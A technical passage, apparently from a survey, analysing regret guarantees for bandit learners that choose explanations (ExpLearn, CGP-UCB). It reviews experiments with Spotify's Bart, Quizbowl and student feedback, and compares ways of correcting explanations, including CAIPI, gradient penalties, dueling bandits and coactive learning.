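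Two other versions of the guarantee are worth comparing on this image. Krause and Ong also treat the case where f is itself a random draw from the Gaussian process. For a finite number |X| of triples, β_t is then 2 ln(|X| t² π²/(6δ)), with neither the 300 nor γ_t in it. The other version keeps the bounded norm but uses a better analysis of the error bars. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, state it as a standard result. With the model's noise variance set to σ², it amounts to replacing √β_t by at most

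B + √(2γ_t + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The rest of the proof is unchanged. The table gives the results for the recurring image, with σ² = 0.25 and δ = 0.05.

| Version | √β after 100 scores | Scores until the bound is below T | Time at ten seconds per score | Scores until average regret is below 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded norm, Krause and Ong | 2,160 | 6 trillion | 1.9 million years | 1.4 quadrillion |
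| Bounded norm, newer error bars | 9.8 | 191,000 | 22 days | 43 million |
| Reward drawn from the prior | 7.8 | 48,000 | 5.5 days | 9.5 million |

On this image, a learner that never highlights a corner scores 0 and loses 1 in every round. The theorem that ExpLearn relies on doesn't rule out such a learner during the first six trillion scores.

Most of the six trillion comes from the error bars used in the proof. Newer error bars reduce it by a factor of about 30 million, to 191,000, for the same image, person and kernel. Even that is far more than the problem requires. If the noise is Gaussian, a learner can give the right label and show each single-pixel mask 40 times. Corner pixels average 0.5 and the others 0, so after 1,000 scores it can identify all four corners with a probability of about 98%. It has lost 920 by then and, if it identified the corners correctly, loses nothing afterwards,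 so its average regret drops below 0.1 after 9,200 scores. This strategy relies on all relevant pixels counting equally, which the theorem does not assume.

The last row of the table has the best rate, but its condition is hard to interpret when the scores come from a person. It would mean that a physician's standards are a function drawn at random from the learner's own model, and that the guarantee may fail for an unlucky draw. Rewards drawn this way can also exceed 1, so an average loss of 1 is a smaller part of their range. The bounded-norm versions hold for every reward function whose norm is at most B.

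The √β column matters in practice because the theorem only covers a learner that uses the theorem's β_t. With √β at 2,160, a pair's uncertainty outweighs its estimated score so heavily that the learner would do almost nothing except explore, and nobody would run it this way with a person. Srinivas and colleagues found in simulations that even the much smaller β_t of the prior-based version worked better when divided by five. Behrens and colleagues advise the opposite, saying that increasing β_t often improves convergence. They credit this advice to Krause and Ong, whose main text doesn't recommend it.

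### Growth with the number of features

The recurring image was an easy case because its kernel is linear. For a linear kernel in d dimensions, Srinivas and colleagues show that γ_T grows like d ln T. For the RBF kernel, which ExpLearn used in its experiments, their bound on γ_T grows like (ln T)^{d+1}. They call this a weak dependence on d because d appears only as the exponent of a logarithm. That description is accurate when there are only a few dimensions.

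With 1,000 scores and a leading constant of 1, the formula gives an information gain of 48 for one dimension, 330 for two and 2,277 for three. But the information gain from 1,000 scores can never exceed 805 at this noise level, so with three dimensions the formula already gives a looser bound than assuming that no two triples are similar.

In ExpLearn, d counts the features of the instance and the explanation together. Krause and Ong point out that the product of two RBF kernels is an RBF kernel on the combined inputs. A Colors image with one number per pixel and an explanation with one weight per pixel together have 50 dimensions, so the exponent on ln T is 51. With a constant of 1, (ln T)^51 does not fall below T until T is around 10^125.

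Krause and Ong also bound the information gain when a designer combines kernels in other ways. For a sum,

γ_T(k ⊕ k′) ≤ γ_T(k) + γ_T(k′) + 2 ln T,

and for a product in which k′ has finite rank m,

γ_T(k ⊗ k′) ≤ m γ_T(k) + m ln T.

A kernel on two labels has rank 2, so the label at most doubles the information gain, apart from the logarithm. The sum rule helps more. The compromise kernel from the Colors experiments adds the similarities of instances and explanations, which lowers the exponent from 51 to 26. The bound is still useless at any realistic T, but the comparison partly explains why the sum is appealing. The sum assumes that the best explanation does not depend on the patient, so the learner has much less to learn.

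Because the set of masks and images is finite, γ_T eventually grows only like ln T. With 67 million pairs per image, however, this slower growth starts too late to matter.

### The person who scores

The theorem requires one fixed reward function. Behrens and colleagues acknowledge that people can be inconsistent or change their preferences, but treat this as separate from their contribution. They also argue that the noise condition is mild because it allows correlated noise, and so covers annotation mistakes and temporary inattention.

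The bound assumes that the noise averages zero given everything that happened before. The size of the errors may depend on the past, so a physician may score more erratically when she is tired, but the errors must be uncorrelated from round to round. A physician violates the condition if she marks more harshly after a run of bad explanations, stays close to the last number she gave, or clicks 0.5 when she isn't paying attention.

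Behrens and colleagues also apply a theorem for noise that never exceeds σ, although they define the noise as Gaussian with variance σ². Gaussian noise exceeds its standard deviation about a third of the time and has no upper limit. It would also push some scores outside the range from 0 to 1 that they specify. The mismatch is easy to repair because the error bars in Bogunovic and Krause require only sub-Gaussian noise, meaning that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. Both Gaussian and bounded noise meet this condition.

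### A universal kernel does not ensure a finite norm

The requirement that f have a finite norm is more serious, because a universal kernel such as the RBF kernel does not guarantee it. Behrens and colleagues argue that it does, on the grounds that f has a finite norm as long as the kernel is expressive enough. But a universal kernel can approximate a continuous function as closely as desired even if that function has no finite norm, since the norms of the approximations can grow without limit as they improve.

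Suppose two patients are nearly identical, but the prediction "sick" is right for one and wrong for the other. With the same explanation, the scores are +1 and −1. If the similarity between the two triples is k, any function that fits both scores has a norm of at least √(2/(1 − k)). This minimum is about 14 for a similarity of 0.99 and 141 for 0.9999. If patients vary continuously, such pairs exist with k arbitrarily close to 1, so no finite norm is enough to fit them all.

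The rewards in Behrens and colleagues' experiments change sign when the label is wrong, so over continuous instances they jump at the boundary between the classes. Universality covers only continuous functions, so it doesn't cover these rewards either. Behrens and colleagues criticise self-explaining neural networks for assuming that explanations vary smoothly, which is wrong near the decision boundary, but ExpLearn with an RBF kernel makes a similar assumption about scores.

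A continuous reward function can still fall outside the bounded-norm guarantee. Srinivas and colleagues note that functions drawn from the Gaussian process have an infinite norm with probability 1, except in finite-dimensional cases such as the linear kernel. This is true even for an RBF kernel, where the functions are smooth. The guarantee therefore excludes practically every reward function that the learner's own model would generate. Krause and Ong's theorem accordingly lists a bounded norm and a draw from the prior as alternative assumptions, and neither includes the other as a special case.

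On a finite collection of images and masks, every reward function has a finite norm under the RBF kernel. The learner still needs an upper limit B on that norm to set β_t. Krause and Ong suggest guessing a value and doubling it when necessary.

Bogunovic and Krause worked out what happens when f lies outside the assumed class. Suppose some function with a norm of at most B stays within ε of f everywhere. Their algorithm, EC-GP-UCB, widens the error bars by adding ε√t/√λ to the multiplier of the standard deviation, where λ is the noise variance in the model. With ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.25, this adds 10 after 10,000 rounds. The regret is then of order

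B√(γ_T T) + γ_T √T + εT√γ_T.

The last term grows at least in proportion to T, so the learner loses its no-regret guarantee. Bogunovic and Krause also prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss of order εT. With the 25-pixel kernel, √γ_T is about 9.6 after 10,000 scores, so a misfit of 0.05 adds roughly 0.5 to the bound on average regret, before constants. *Approximation Theory Based Methods for RKHS Bandits* (2020) replaces the kernel function with a finite-dimensional linear one and gives an explicit version of the bound. The extra loss in that version is 2εT plus a term in which ε multiplies the information gain itself instead of its square root.

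Bogunovic and Krause note that a universal kernel can approximate a continuous reward to within any ε above zero if B is large enough, so the learner can reduce the ε term by accepting a larger B term. Whether the average regret can still reach zero depends on how fast B has to grow as ε shrinks, which universality does not determine.

Plain CGP-UCB, which ExpLearn uses, lacks this protection because its error bars are not valid when the kernel does not fit. EC-GP-UCB requires ε as an input. Bogunovic and Krause's second algorithm does not, but it permanently eliminates bad options, so the options must be the same in every round. When contexts change between rounds, they run several copies of EC-GP-UCB with different guesses for ε and drop any copy whose rewards are lower than its regret bound allows. This works if patients are drawn independently from one population, whereas Krause and Ong's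 theorem allows any sequence of patients.

### When the learner cannot find the best pair

The proof also assumes that the learner shows the pair whose error bar has the highest upper end. With a linear kernel on masks, the pair with the highest estimate is easy to find, because each pixel adds its own weight to the estimate and the learner highlights the pixels with positive weights. If the kernel divides by the size of the mask, as cosine similarity does, the learner only has to sort the pixels first. With a quadratic kernel, every two pixels also have a joint weight, so whether to highlight one pixel depends on all the others.

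Optimising such a sum is NP-hard in general because it includes max-cut, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Each pixel stands for a node, with highlighted pixels in one group and the rest in the other. A link between pixels j and k contributes z_j + z_k − 2z_j z_k, which is 1 if exactly one of them is highlighted and 0 otherwise. Adding these contributions gives the number of links between the groups as a quadratic function of the mask.

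Adding the exploration term can make the search hard even with a linear kernel, which Behrens and colleagues count among the easy cases, because the variance contains a weight for every pair of pixels.

If the learner settles for a pair whose upper end is within η of the highest, the proof still goes through with one change:

r_t ≤ 2√β_t σ_{t−1}(ξ_t) + η.

Over T rounds this adds ηT, so a fixed η of 0.05 leaves an average regret of up to 0.05, however many answers are scored. If the search improves over time, with η_t = 1/√t, the extra loss is at most 2√T and the learner stays no-regret. A solver that guarantees a percentage of the optimum is less helpful, because when √β is around 2,000, the upper ends can also be in the thousands, and a 1% error is then larger than the entire range of scores.

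Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that finding the maximum may be hard and rely on search heuristics, which they describe as very effective in practice. They also assume that getting a score takes more resources than searching for the next option, which is plausible when a physician gives the score. But a heuristic that usually finds a good pair doesn't provide an η, and the regret bound requires one.

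### What newer results change

Srinivas, Krause and colleagues had no lower bounds for kernels such as the RBF when they published the journal version, *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2012), and could not tell how much of the regret was avoidable. *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2017) addressed that question. For the Matérn kernel, whose parameter ν sets how smooth the reward is, *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025) gives a lower bound on worst-case regret of order T^{(ν+d)/(2ν+d)}.

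No algorithm can remove the dimension d from the exponent. If the same image recurs every time, explanations give each of its 25 pixels a real-valued weight, and ν = 2.5, then worst-case average regret falls no faster than T^{−1/12}. Halving it takes about 4,000 times as many scores, compared with about seven times as many for two pixels. This agrees with the simulations in *High-dimensional Nonparametric Contextual Bandit Problem*, where CGP-UCB hardly learned once ten input dimensions affected the reward. Only stronger assumptions can improve the rate, for example that few features affect the reward or that the reward is linear.

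The upper bounds have improved since the 2011 theorem, which gives a regret of γ_T √T. *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* lists several algorithms that reach about √(γ_T T) on finite sets of options. For the 25-pixel kernel after 100,000 scores, the newer bound is smaller by a factor of 11. These algorithms achieve it by restricting which options the learner may still choose, which is awkward when every patient brings a new set of options. Bogunovic and Krause had the same difficulty with their second algorithm.

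For the simpler upper-confidence rule without contexts, *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proves a regret bound of √T, up to logarithmic factors, for RBF kernels and sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels. The result requires the reward to be drawn from the prior. *On Improved Regret Bounds In Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Noise* (2024) claims to extend the better prior-based rates to a fixed reward function with Gaussian noise, the setting Behrens and colleagues describe. Its method bounds the error at one point at a time. Such arguments need care because the learner picks its points based on earlier scores, and a bound for a point fixed in advance may not hold for the point it picks.

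Iwazaki (2025), in *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret*, shows that total regret can stay below a constant however long the learner runs, again for smooth kernels. The result requires noiseless scores, so it could apply to a program that computes each score exactly, but not to a physician. *Improved Regret Analysis in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2025) allows noise whose variance changes over time, which suits a person who becomes more or less careful, but not one whose standards shift.

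All three fixed-function results, from 2024 and 2025, assume a known kernel and a bounded norm. *Practical Efficient Global Optimization is No-regret* (2026) makes the same assumptions and proves a no-regret result for a different selection rule, based on expected improvement, whose regret was still an open question in 2012. To apply any of these results to explanations, a designer would have to know, before the first score, how similar two explanations seem to the person who will judge them.

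## What have experiments with bandit learners of explanations found?

ExpLearn's regret bound is uninformative for any number of scores a person could realistically give, so only experiments can show whether the learner improves fast enough to be useful. Behrens and colleagues ran it on two datasets, Colors and Banknote, with a program standing in for the person. They tested relevance masks and importance weights on Colors, and decision-tree paths on Banknote. They did not test rankings, the remaining type of explanation they proposed.

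### Simulated scores

The Banknote dataset contains 1,372 banknotes, 610 of them counterfeit, and describes each with four numbers extracted from an image. To get correct explanations, Behrens and colleagues trained a decision tree in advance and took the path that each note follows through it. The learner gave a label and a set of conditions from a path in the tree. The program scored the set by its Jaccard similarity to the correct path and negated the score if the label was wrong. A high score therefore meant that the learner's conditions matched those on the tree's path, which may not reflect what makes a note counterfeit.

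Average regret per round fell on both datasets and for every type of explanation. On Banknote it dropped quickly and then levelled off after about 60 rounds. Behrens and colleagues plot the results and describe them in words but give no final values.

The choice of kernel mattered more on Colors than on Banknote. The compromise kernel, which adds the similarities of instances and explanations, generally did better on Colors. On Banknote all variants performed similarly, with the full product slightly ahead. Behrens and colleagues attribute the difference to correlation, arguing that the pixels in Colors are uncorrelated while the features in a decision tree are correlated.

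A more direct explanation is that the compromise kernel assumes one ranking of explanations for all instances with the same label. Under the corner rule, the relevant pixels are the four corners in every image, so this assumption is true for correctly labelled images, whether or not the pixels are correlated. Scores from one image therefore apply to all later ones. With importance weights, the signs can vary between images, so the assumption holds less exactly, but the relevant positions stay the same. Two genuine banknotes, however, can reach different leaves of the tree. If the learner ranks explanations identically for both, its top choice is wrong for at least one.

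Behrens and colleagues suspect that regret on Banknote levelled off because their score ignored the order of the conditions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the set of conditions shared by two complete paths through the same tree already determines their order. The paths share every condition from the root until they diverge, and normally none after that. Order could matter for incomplete sets of conditions, which the experiment seems to have allowed.

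The Jaccard score has another weakness that could slow the learner. Suppose all paths have five conditions. A path that leaves the correct one only at the last condition shares four of six distinct conditions with it and scores 0.67 with the right label. A path that takes the wrong branch at the root scores 0 with either label, so the learner learns nothing about whether the note is genuine. The learner may reach the right part of the tree and then gain little from each further score. The experiment does not separate these possible causes.

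Behrens and colleagues also compared CGP-UCB with a strategy that asks for scores on random pairs. CGP-UCB usually did better, but random exploration seemed to help on Banknote. This result would be very strange if regret had its usual meaning, because a strategy that picks one of two labels at random earns 0 on average, as its positive and negative scores cancel out. If the best pair earns 1, the random strategy's regret stays at 1 per round.

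The way they measured regret probably explains this. They write that, for a fair comparison, they computed it for the best arm rather than the arm shown to the user. Taken literally, this would make regret zero, so they presumably evaluated the pair that the model rated highest at that point. The curves would then be closer to simple regret, which ignores losses from exploring. A physician working with the random strategy would still see a random diagnosis and a random explanation in every round, however good the model had become.

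They also do not state which β_t they used or how they searched the millions of possible masks for each image. The experiments therefore can't show how the theorem's exploration schedule would perform.

The experiments lack a comparison with a classifier that learns from labels alone, which would be the most useful one to add. With relevance masks and decision-tree paths, the sign of any nonzero score reveals the correct label, so ExpLearn gets information about the label as well as the explanation. With importance weights the sign is ambiguous, because the similarity itself can be negative. A classifier trained on just the revealed labels would show how much the rest of the score contributes. On Colors it could not tell the two rules apart, but it might well predict labels better than ExpLearn after the same number of rounds. Behrens and colleagues don't report how often the label was right,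 only regret, which combines performance on labels and explanations.

They rightly describe the evidence as preliminary. The larger of the two problems has only 25 pixels, and the simulated scores came from one fixed formula rather than from people.

### Clicks on recommended music

Bandits have chosen explanations for real users, but they learned from rewards that did not require users to judge the explanations. McInerney, Lacker and colleagues (2018), in *Explore, Exploit, and Explain*, describe Bart, a bandit that they tested on the home page of the music service Spotify. The page arranges playlists and other items in rows called shelves, and each shelf comes with an explanation of why its items are there. Bart learns which item and which explanation to show each user.

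As in ExpLearn, each arm in Bart is a pair, here an item and an explanation. Bart predicts the user's response to a pair with a factorization machine, a model that captures interactions between features with relatively few parameters. The features include the user's region, age group and recent listening, and the time of day. If an explanation works for many users who listen in the morning, the model can apply that to a new item without testing the combination first. A bandit that treated every pair as unrelated would have to try each one many times.

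Bart has to explore because a recommender that only repeats past successes can drop good items by chance. McInerney and colleagues give the example of two items that users click 10% of the time. If the recommender shows each item ten times, their observed click rates will match in only 31.3% of cases. A given item has a 35% chance of getting no clicks, and a recommender without exploration would then stop showing it.

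Epsilon-greedy, which they use as an illustration, is a simple way to explore. With probability 1 − ε the recommender shows the option it rates best, and otherwise it picks any option at random. With 100 options and ε = 0.1, the top option appears with probability 0.901 and each of the others with probability 0.001. Unlike CGP-UCB, this rule explores options already known to be bad as often as those about which nothing is known.

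Its advantage is that the probabilities are known, so the training can correct for them. The logged data consist mostly of options the model already liked, whereas McInerney and colleagues want a model that predicts well for options picked uniformly at random. A standard correction weights each logged response by

(1/|A|) / π(a | x),

where |A| is the number of options and π(a | x) is the probability with which the recommender showed option a in context x. In the example, a response to the top option gets a weight of 0.011 and a response to any other option a weight of 10. One randomly shown item then counts about 900 times as much as one showing of the favourite. This removes the bias towards popular items, but makes the estimates depend heavily on a few rare events.

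In their abstract, printed in ACM RecSys' *Paper Session 1* (2018), McInerney and colleagues report a significant improvement in user engagement, both on historical logs and in tests with live traffic. The abstract gives no figure for the improvement and does not separate the effect of better explanations from that of better items. The live test is still much stronger evidence of practical value than a simulation, because real users responded to what the bandit showed them.

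The logs record whether a user streamed an item. The patent on the system, *Personalizing explainable recommendations with bandits* (2023), gives click-through rate and the probability of consumption as examples of "satisfaction". McInerney and colleagues were more careful in 2018, when they listed whether the reward approximates user satisfaction as an open question. They also noted that Bart estimates an absolute reward for each item, although people judge items more naturally by comparing them.

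A stream is even weaker evidence about the explanation. Someone who sees a favourite album will probably play it under any heading. Bart can vary the headings across many users to estimate whether one of them raises the streaming rate, but this measures how persuasive the heading is. A heading can be persuasive even if it has nothing to do with why the model picked the album.

How persuasive an explanation is also depends on the cost of the decision. At the same ACM RecSys session, Kleinerman, Rosenfeld and Kraus presented experiments with 287 participants on simulated and real dating platforms. They compared explanations of why both people would benefit from a match with explanations that considered only the person receiving the recommendation. The two-sided explanations worked better when accepting a match had a significant monetary or emotional cost, and worse when it had almost none.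 These were not bandit experiments, but they suggest that a bandit trained on clicks that cost users nothing could learn to prefer the wrong explanations for decisions with serious consequences.

### Answers in a quiz game

In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) used a reward that depends on whether the person answers correctly. Their players competed at Quizbowl, a trivia game that reveals each question word by word, starting with the most obscure clue. A player can interrupt at any time to answer but gets only one attempt, so knowing when to trust a guess is important.

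A language model guessed along and updated its guess after every four words. All players saw this guess. A bandit decided which of the following to show with it:

- the model's five top guesses with its confidence in each
- four similar questions from its training data
- highlights on the important words of the question
- matching highlights on the similar questions
- a suggestion to answer now or wait, called Autopilot.

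Only 20 displays are possible because some combinations make no sense, such as highlights on similar questions that the player can't see. Each player had a separate bandit, which chose a display at the start of each question and kept it until the end. Its inputs described the question, the model's confidence, the highlights and the player's record so far. Its algorithm, LinUCB, follows the same principle as CGP-UCB but estimates rewards with a linear model.

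The reward was expected wins, a measure that gives a correct answer more credit the earlier it comes. A correct answer earns 0.3 halfway through the question and 0.05 at the end. Feng and Boyd-Graber used weights estimated from earlier games, so that the credit reflects the chance of beating an opponent.

Twenty crowdworkers each answered 60 questions alone, and 20 experienced Quizbowl players competed against one another on 144 new questions. Feng and Boyd-Graber compared the bandit with a random choice of display, all explanations at once, Autopilot alone, and no explanations. They tested the no-explanation condition only on the crowdworkers. They also let Autopilot play without a human.

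Both experts and crowdworkers scored highest on average when the bandit chose which explanations they saw. Experts with the bandit also beat Autopilot playing alone, and their lead over experts who saw every explanation grew as the game went on. Crowdworkers without explanations did much worse than Autopilot alone. Those with the bandit roughly matched it, but they scored only slightly higher than crowdworkers who saw every explanation.

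Each crowdworker's bandit had only 60 questions to learn from, an average of three for each of the 20 displays. The experts' bandits at first favoured the list of alternative guesses and took about 60 questions to settle on highlights first, similar questions second and alternatives third. An earlier study by Feng and Boyd-Graber had found the same order of usefulness. The crowdworkers' sessions ended at about the point where the experts' bandits settled, which may be why the crowdworkers gained so little from theirs.

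The comparison with random displays is the most informative test of the bandit because it rules out variety alone as the cause of the improvement. But the groups were small. If Feng and Boyd-Graber divided the 20 crowdworkers evenly among the five conditions with a human player, each condition had four people, and one strong player could shift the group's average considerably. They also tested only one game and acknowledge that the results of such studies depend on many factors they could not model.

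Players did not always follow the model. Anyone who followed Autopilot exactly and gave the model's guess would have matched the model's score, but both groups scored lower than the model when Autopilot was their only explanation. The richer displays apparently helped players decide when to rely on the model and when on their own knowledge.

Expected wins is a better reward than a stream in that an explanation earns nothing if it leads a player to a wrong answer. But it doesn't measure whether the explanation is correct. If the model's guess is right, highlights on irrelevant words may make a player confident enough to answer early, and the bandit will show highlights more often. An accurate explanation earns nothing extra if the player already knew the answer. And because the bandit only switches displays on and off, even perfect feedback could not change how the model reaches its guesses.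 The physician who sees that a classifier relies on a streak could get a different display from such a bandit, but could not stop the classifier from using the streak.

### Ratings from students

Experiments in online education have used feedback closer to ExpLearn's, because students rated explanations directly. In *AXIS*, Williams, Kim and colleagues asked students to write, revise and evaluate explanations while they solved problems. A learning algorithm used these evaluations to choose which explanation to show the next student. In a case study and a randomized experiment, the system found explanations that students considered helpful. Students who received them also learned more than students who practised in the default way.

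A teacher has to choose whether to reward explanations for being rated helpful or for improving learning. *Making Static Lessons Adaptive through Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* describes the same system, which lets the instructor compare explanations either by students' ratings or by their performance on a related problem. A student may give a high rating to an explanation that makes a sorting algorithm feel easy and still be unable to apply the algorithm to a new list. In *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025) use bandits on a far larger scale to learn which hint or other help to offer after a wrong answer to each question. Their reward is also based on student outcomes, and they found trade-offs between the outcomes that a policy could optimise.

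These systems have an easier task than ExpLearn. The correct answer is known in advance, so the bandit chooses only the explanation, and from a limited pool. Many students work on the same question, so the system can collect many responses to each option, whereas a physician's patients differ and the learner has millions of possible masks for each one. The explanations in AXIS also give the reasons an answer is correct, not how a program arrived at it. A student or teacher can check such an explanation against the problem itself, but the physician would need access to the classifier's workings to check whether it used the lung tissue it highlights.

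## What changes when people correct or compare explanations instead of scoring them?

A physician who scores a diagnosis and its explanation at 0.5 has usually seen what is wrong, but the learner receives only the number. Behrens and colleagues mention rankings as an alternative because scoring may feel unnatural, but a ranking doesn't show what is wrong either. Teso and colleagues' survey of explanations in interactive learning lists 15 methods for debugging a model. None of them has the person give a score, and eight have the person correct which features the explanation treats as relevant.

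### Crossing out a feature

CAIPI, the algorithm Teso and Kersting built for their loop, turns corrections into training data. When the learner labels a scan "sick" and highlights the streak, the physician crosses out the streak. CAIPI copies the scan, fills the streak's pixels with random values, keeps the label "sick", and adds the copy to the training set. It can make several copies per crossed-out feature and can take replacement values from other scans with the same label. Then it retrains the classifier, which can no longer fit all the copies by relying on the streak.

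An example with two features shows the effect. Let "lung" be 1 if the lung is diseased and −1 if it is healthy, and let "streak" be 1 if there is a streak and −1 if there isn't. Suppose the training set has one sick patient (1, 1) and one healthy patient (−1, −1). A linear classifier computes w₁ · lung + w₂ · streak and predicts "sick" if the result is positive. A support vector machine chooses the smallest weights that make the result at least 1 for every sick training patient and at most −1 for every healthy one. Here it chooses (0.5, 0.5), so it relies on the streak as much as on the lung, and a patient with a healthy lung and a streak gets exactly 0.

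After the correction, CAIPI adds the copy (1, −1) with the label "sick". The weights must now satisfy w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 as well as w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest such weights are (1, 0). The classifier now ignores the streak, and the patient with the healthy lung gets −1. Teso and Kersting justify their method with a similar argument about linear classifiers. In a neural network, copies penalize reliance on the streak but don't force its influence to zero.

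They tested the copies on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, after adding the same kind of misleading patch as in Decoy MNIST. Without corrections, a neural network classified 48% of the test images correctly. One copy of each training image raised this to 82%, and five copies raised it to 86%. But five copies of every image make the training set six times as large, and someone must first mark the patch in every original.

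On the Colors dataset, a standard support vector machine hardly responded to corrections, but a version that favours rules with few features moved clearly towards whichever rule the corrections supported. Corrections can steer a learner away from a rule, but the learner must also be able to learn the alternative.

CAIPI also depends on the label staying correct after the change. If the physician mistakes a faint shadow for a streak and crosses it out, CAIPI adds copies of the scan that are still labelled "sick" but no longer show the sign of disease. Teso and Kersting suggest giving copies less weight when corrections may be unreliable.

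### Penalising the gradient

Ross and colleagues leave the data alone and change what the network minimises in training. Their loss is

L = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i².

The first term penalises wrong labels. In it, y_nk is 1 if case n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability that the network gives to that class. The second term contains the corrections. A_nd is 1 if a person has marked feature d as irrelevant in case n, and the derivative, called the input gradient, measures how much the network's output responds to a small change in that feature. Cases without corrections have zeros in A, so the second term is zero for them. The third term keeps the network's parameters θ small.

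A classifier can use the logistic function to turn the weighted sum into a probability p. For the sick patient (1, 1), weights of (1, 1) and (2, 0) both give a sum of 2, a probability of 0.88 and a label loss of 0.13, so the label cannot distinguish the two classifiers. If the physician has marked the streak, the derivative in the second term is w₂(1 − 2p), which is −0.76 for the first classifier and 0 for the second. With λ₁ = 1, the penalty adds 0.58 to the first classifier's loss and nothing to the second's.

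Because the penalty uses logarithms, a network can't avoid it by making confident predictions while still relying on the streak. If the weighted sum is 6, the derivative of the probability is only 0.0025 · w₂, but the derivative used in the penalty is still about −w₂. In this two-class example the penalty vanishes at p = 0.5, but a network that predicts 0.5 incurs label loss.

Choosing λ₁ is difficult. The usual method is to try several values on held-out data, but if those data contain the same misleading patches, a network that uses the patches will score better. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with much larger values the network did no better than chance.

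Marking the patches in every training image raised test accuracy on Decoy MNIST from 55% to the level the same network reached on ordinary digits. On Colors, marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, made the network switch to the top-middle rule. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

Ross and colleagues also describe a variant in which nobody corrects explanations. It trains a network, marks the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains a second network to avoid them, and repeats the process. An expert then compares the networks and picks the one with the best reasons. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy on ordinary digits, although some later networks used the patches again.

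### Six ways of using a correction

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six correction methods. Two are CAIPI's copies and the loss of Ross and colleagues. Three others (RRR-G, RBR and CDEP) also penalise attention to the wrong region but measure attention differently. The sixth, HINT, rewards attention to the right region.

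The table gives test accuracy on the clothing images with patches, where the uncorrected network reached 58.3%. The other columns give the change in accuracy on Decoy MNIST, in percentage points, when a program marked the whole region the method needs, only part of it, or an area with neither patch nor digit. The region was the digit for HINT and the patch for the other five methods.

| Method | Accuracy on clothing | Whole region marked | Part marked | Unrelated area marked |
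| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input-gradient penalty (Ross and colleagues) | 89.4% | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| RRR-G | 78.6% | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 |
| RBR | 87.6% | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 |
| CDEP | 76.7% | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 |
| HINT | 58.2% | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 |
| CAIPI's copies | 87.7% | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 |

No method was best on every measure. RBR had the highest accuracy on Decoy MNIST, but its accuracy fell by 22 points when the corrections were meaningless. CAIPI's copies were almost unaffected by meaningless corrections but lost two thirds of their benefit when the correction covered half the patch, because the copies still contained the other half. The input-gradient penalty did well throughout and needed only a few dozen marked images, far fewer than the copies did.

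CDEP's accuracy rose by about 18 points whether or not the correction was related to the patch, so the correction can't have caused the improvement. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that CDEP fails a basic sanity check. It would have looked successful if the experiment had used only correct feedback.

The third dataset consisted of photographs of skin lesions, some with coloured patches beside the lesion. None of the methods improved on the uncorrected network's test accuracy of 88.4%, but the explanations changed a good deal. RRR-G penalises attention as measured by Grad-CAM, a tool that produces heat maps for image networks. According to Grad-CAM, the share of the patch area that the network's explanations highlighted fell from 35% to 1%. According to LIME, it fell only from 64% to 35%, so a dermatologist who checked only the Grad-CAM maps would have wrongly thought that the problem was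 solved.

These correction methods have no regret or sample-complexity bounds. Proving a bound would require assumptions about which faults people notice and how a neural network changes when it is trained on their corrections. The protocols that do have bounds assume much simpler learners, and researchers developed most of them for search and recommendation.

### Choosing between two answers

In a dueling bandit, the learner shows two options and observes only which one the person prefers. For the physician, each option would be a diagnosis with an explanation. A common model of her choice says that she prefers option a to option b with probability

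1 / (1 + exp(−(f(a) − f(b))/s)),

where f is her underlying standard and s measures how inconsistent she is. If two masks deserve 0.75 and 0.5 and s is 0.1, she picks the better one 92% of the time. If s is 0.5, she picks it 62% of the time.

Comparisons avoid one problem with scores, which is that a rater's harshness can vary. A physician who scores more harshly on Fridays gives both explanations lower scores, but her preference between them stays the same.

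Regret in this setting is usually the average shortfall of the two options shown, so a learner has zero regret only if it shows the best option twice, which gives a physician nothing to compare. For K unrelated options, *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2012) proved that a learner can achieve regret of order K log T, with a constant that grows as the best options become harder to tell apart. Because this bound grows with K, it is no help with the 67 million pairs for one Colors image.

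The learner must again assume that similar pairs are about equally good. If f is linear in d features, *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (Saha, 2021) gives regret of order d√T, up to logarithms. The bound for CGP-UCB with a linear kernel has the same order, so replacing scores with comparisons changes the constants but not the rate. Yue and colleagues had search engines in mind, where clicks can show which of two result lists a user prefers. Behrens and colleagues did not test comparisons of explanations.

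### Returning a better answer

Coactive learning requires slightly more than a comparison. The learner shows one output, and the person returns a version she considers better, though not necessarily the best. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015) analyse this protocol in *Coactive Learning*, and their main proof is short enough to give here.

Let φ(x, y) list the features of output y for case x, scaled so that the length of the list never exceeds 1. An output can be a label together with an explanation. The learner rates outputs by w_t · φ(x, y), starting with all weights at zero, and shows the output y_t that it rates highest. The person rates outputs by w* · φ(x, y), with weights w* that the learner doesn't know. When she returns ȳ_t, the learner updates its weights to

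w_{t+1} = w_t + φ(x_t, ȳ_t) − φ(x_t, y_t).

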